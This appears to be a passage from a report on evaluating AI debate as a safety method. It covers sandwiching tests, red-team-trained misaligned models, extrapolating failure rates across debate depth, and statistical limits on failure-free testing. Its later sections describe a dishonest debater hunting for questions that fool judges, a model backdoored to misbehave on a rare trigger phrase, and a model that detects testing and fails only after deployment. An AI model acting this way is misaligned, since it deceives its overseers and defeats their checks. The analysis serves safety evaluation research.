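**Sandwiching** compares non-experts who have a model's help with people who have more expertise or better access to information. If non-experts answer 60% of questions correctly alone and 80% after a debate, while experts answer 90%, debate has closed two thirds of the gap. Experiments in which the judge can't read the story are a version of this, since someone who has read it can supply the right answer.

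Sandwiching needs experts who can recognise good answers, so it can't directly test questions too hard for every available expert. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may also be unusually easy for alignment methods, which would hide the methods' failures. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* describes such tests as "only approximate".

Tests with **misaligned test models** start with a known problem. UK AISI proposes that a red team, a group that tries to defeat a safety method, train a model to have bad aims, using any data and training method within a computing limit. A second group then applies the safety method without knowing what the red team did. The test measures how much of the planted behaviour remains. Kenton and colleagues ran a much milder version when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers.

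The value of a good result from this kind of test as evidence depends on the red team having the skill and incentive to succeed, and UK AISI says developers need separate evidence of this. Even a strong red team may not produce the kind of misalignment that would arise naturally in a more capable model. If 40% of a model's answers were dishonest before debate training and 2% were afterwards, researchers would also need to know whether the remaining 2% were scattered or confined to one subject.

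### Extending a curve to larger sizes

Once researchers have results at several sizes, they can fit a curve and use it to predict results at larger sizes, but very different curves can fit the same data. Suppose judges reach the wrong verdict in 1% of debates at depth 1, 1.5% at depth 2 and 2.2% at depth 3. A straight line and a curve that grows by about 48% per level both pass within 0.1 percentage points of all three results.

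| Depth | Straight line | Growth of 48% per level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 35% |

With 1,000 debates per depth, the standard error at depth 3 is almost half a percentage point, so the data give no reason to prefer either curve. Testing at depth 5 would help much more than repeating the debates at depth 3.

Researchers can use a theorem to predict how results should change with depth. In FBS debate, Alice can keep the chance of catching a lie as low as ρ^-d at depth d, so the minimum falls by a factor of ρ with each level. If ρ is 4 and she hides her lies as well as possible, the rate should be one in 16 at depth 2, one in 64 at depth 3 and one in 1,024 at depth 5. Researchers could record the depth 5 prediction before running the deeper debates. A much lower rate would show that the argument or the players weren't meeting the theorem's assumptions,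 while a higher one might only mean that Alice was hiding her lies badly.

Extrapolation fails when something new starts to matter beyond the tested range. A judge might follow 2,000 words of debate but lose track at 20,000, or debaters might use obfuscated arguments only when the tree is too large to search. Errors can also build up slowly until they overwhelm whatever was correcting them. In the earlier amplification example, a smooth curve fitted to the first ten models' failure rates would probably have missed the jump that followed. The forecasts for chains of AI overseers also extended beyond the models tested.

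### What 30,000 debates without a failure show

Suppose a system fails each debate independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in N debates is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If there are no failures in N debates, researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

| Failure rate to rule out | Debates needed with no failures | Debates needed with one failure |
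|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

At an hour each, 30,000 debates would take about 15 years of full-time work. The system would also need a true failure rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 20,000 debates would get through all 30,000 without a failure only 22% of the time. A 90% chance of passing would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 285,000 debates.

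The researchers also have to notice every failure. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/N. And 30,000 debates aren't independent if they consist of 100 debates on each of 300 questions. If a system always fails on some questions and never on others, this test has only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1%.

The bound applies to questions drawn the same way as those in the test, but an adversary can choose questions differently. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a question contains a particular phrase, which appears in one question in a million. A test of 30,000 questions would have about a 3% chance of including the phrase, but anyone who knew it could trigger the failure every time. A model that can detect testing could also pass any number of tests and still fail afterwards.

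The adversary may not even need a special trigger. If judges get one question in 10,000 wrong and a dishonest debater can search through 10,000 questions, the debater has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the judges get wrong. The overall failure rate could still be exactly what the test allowed, but the failures would occur where the debater wants them.

Even without an adversary, results on one kind of question can be a poor guide to results on another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers but only 25% of the right ones.

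Even a small share of new kinds of questions can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a test supports a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, but 1% of the questions in actual use are of a kind the test didn't include. If nothing is known about how the system does on those questions, it might fail on all of them. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about 1%, a hundred times higher, and running more debates on the familiar questions won't reduce it.
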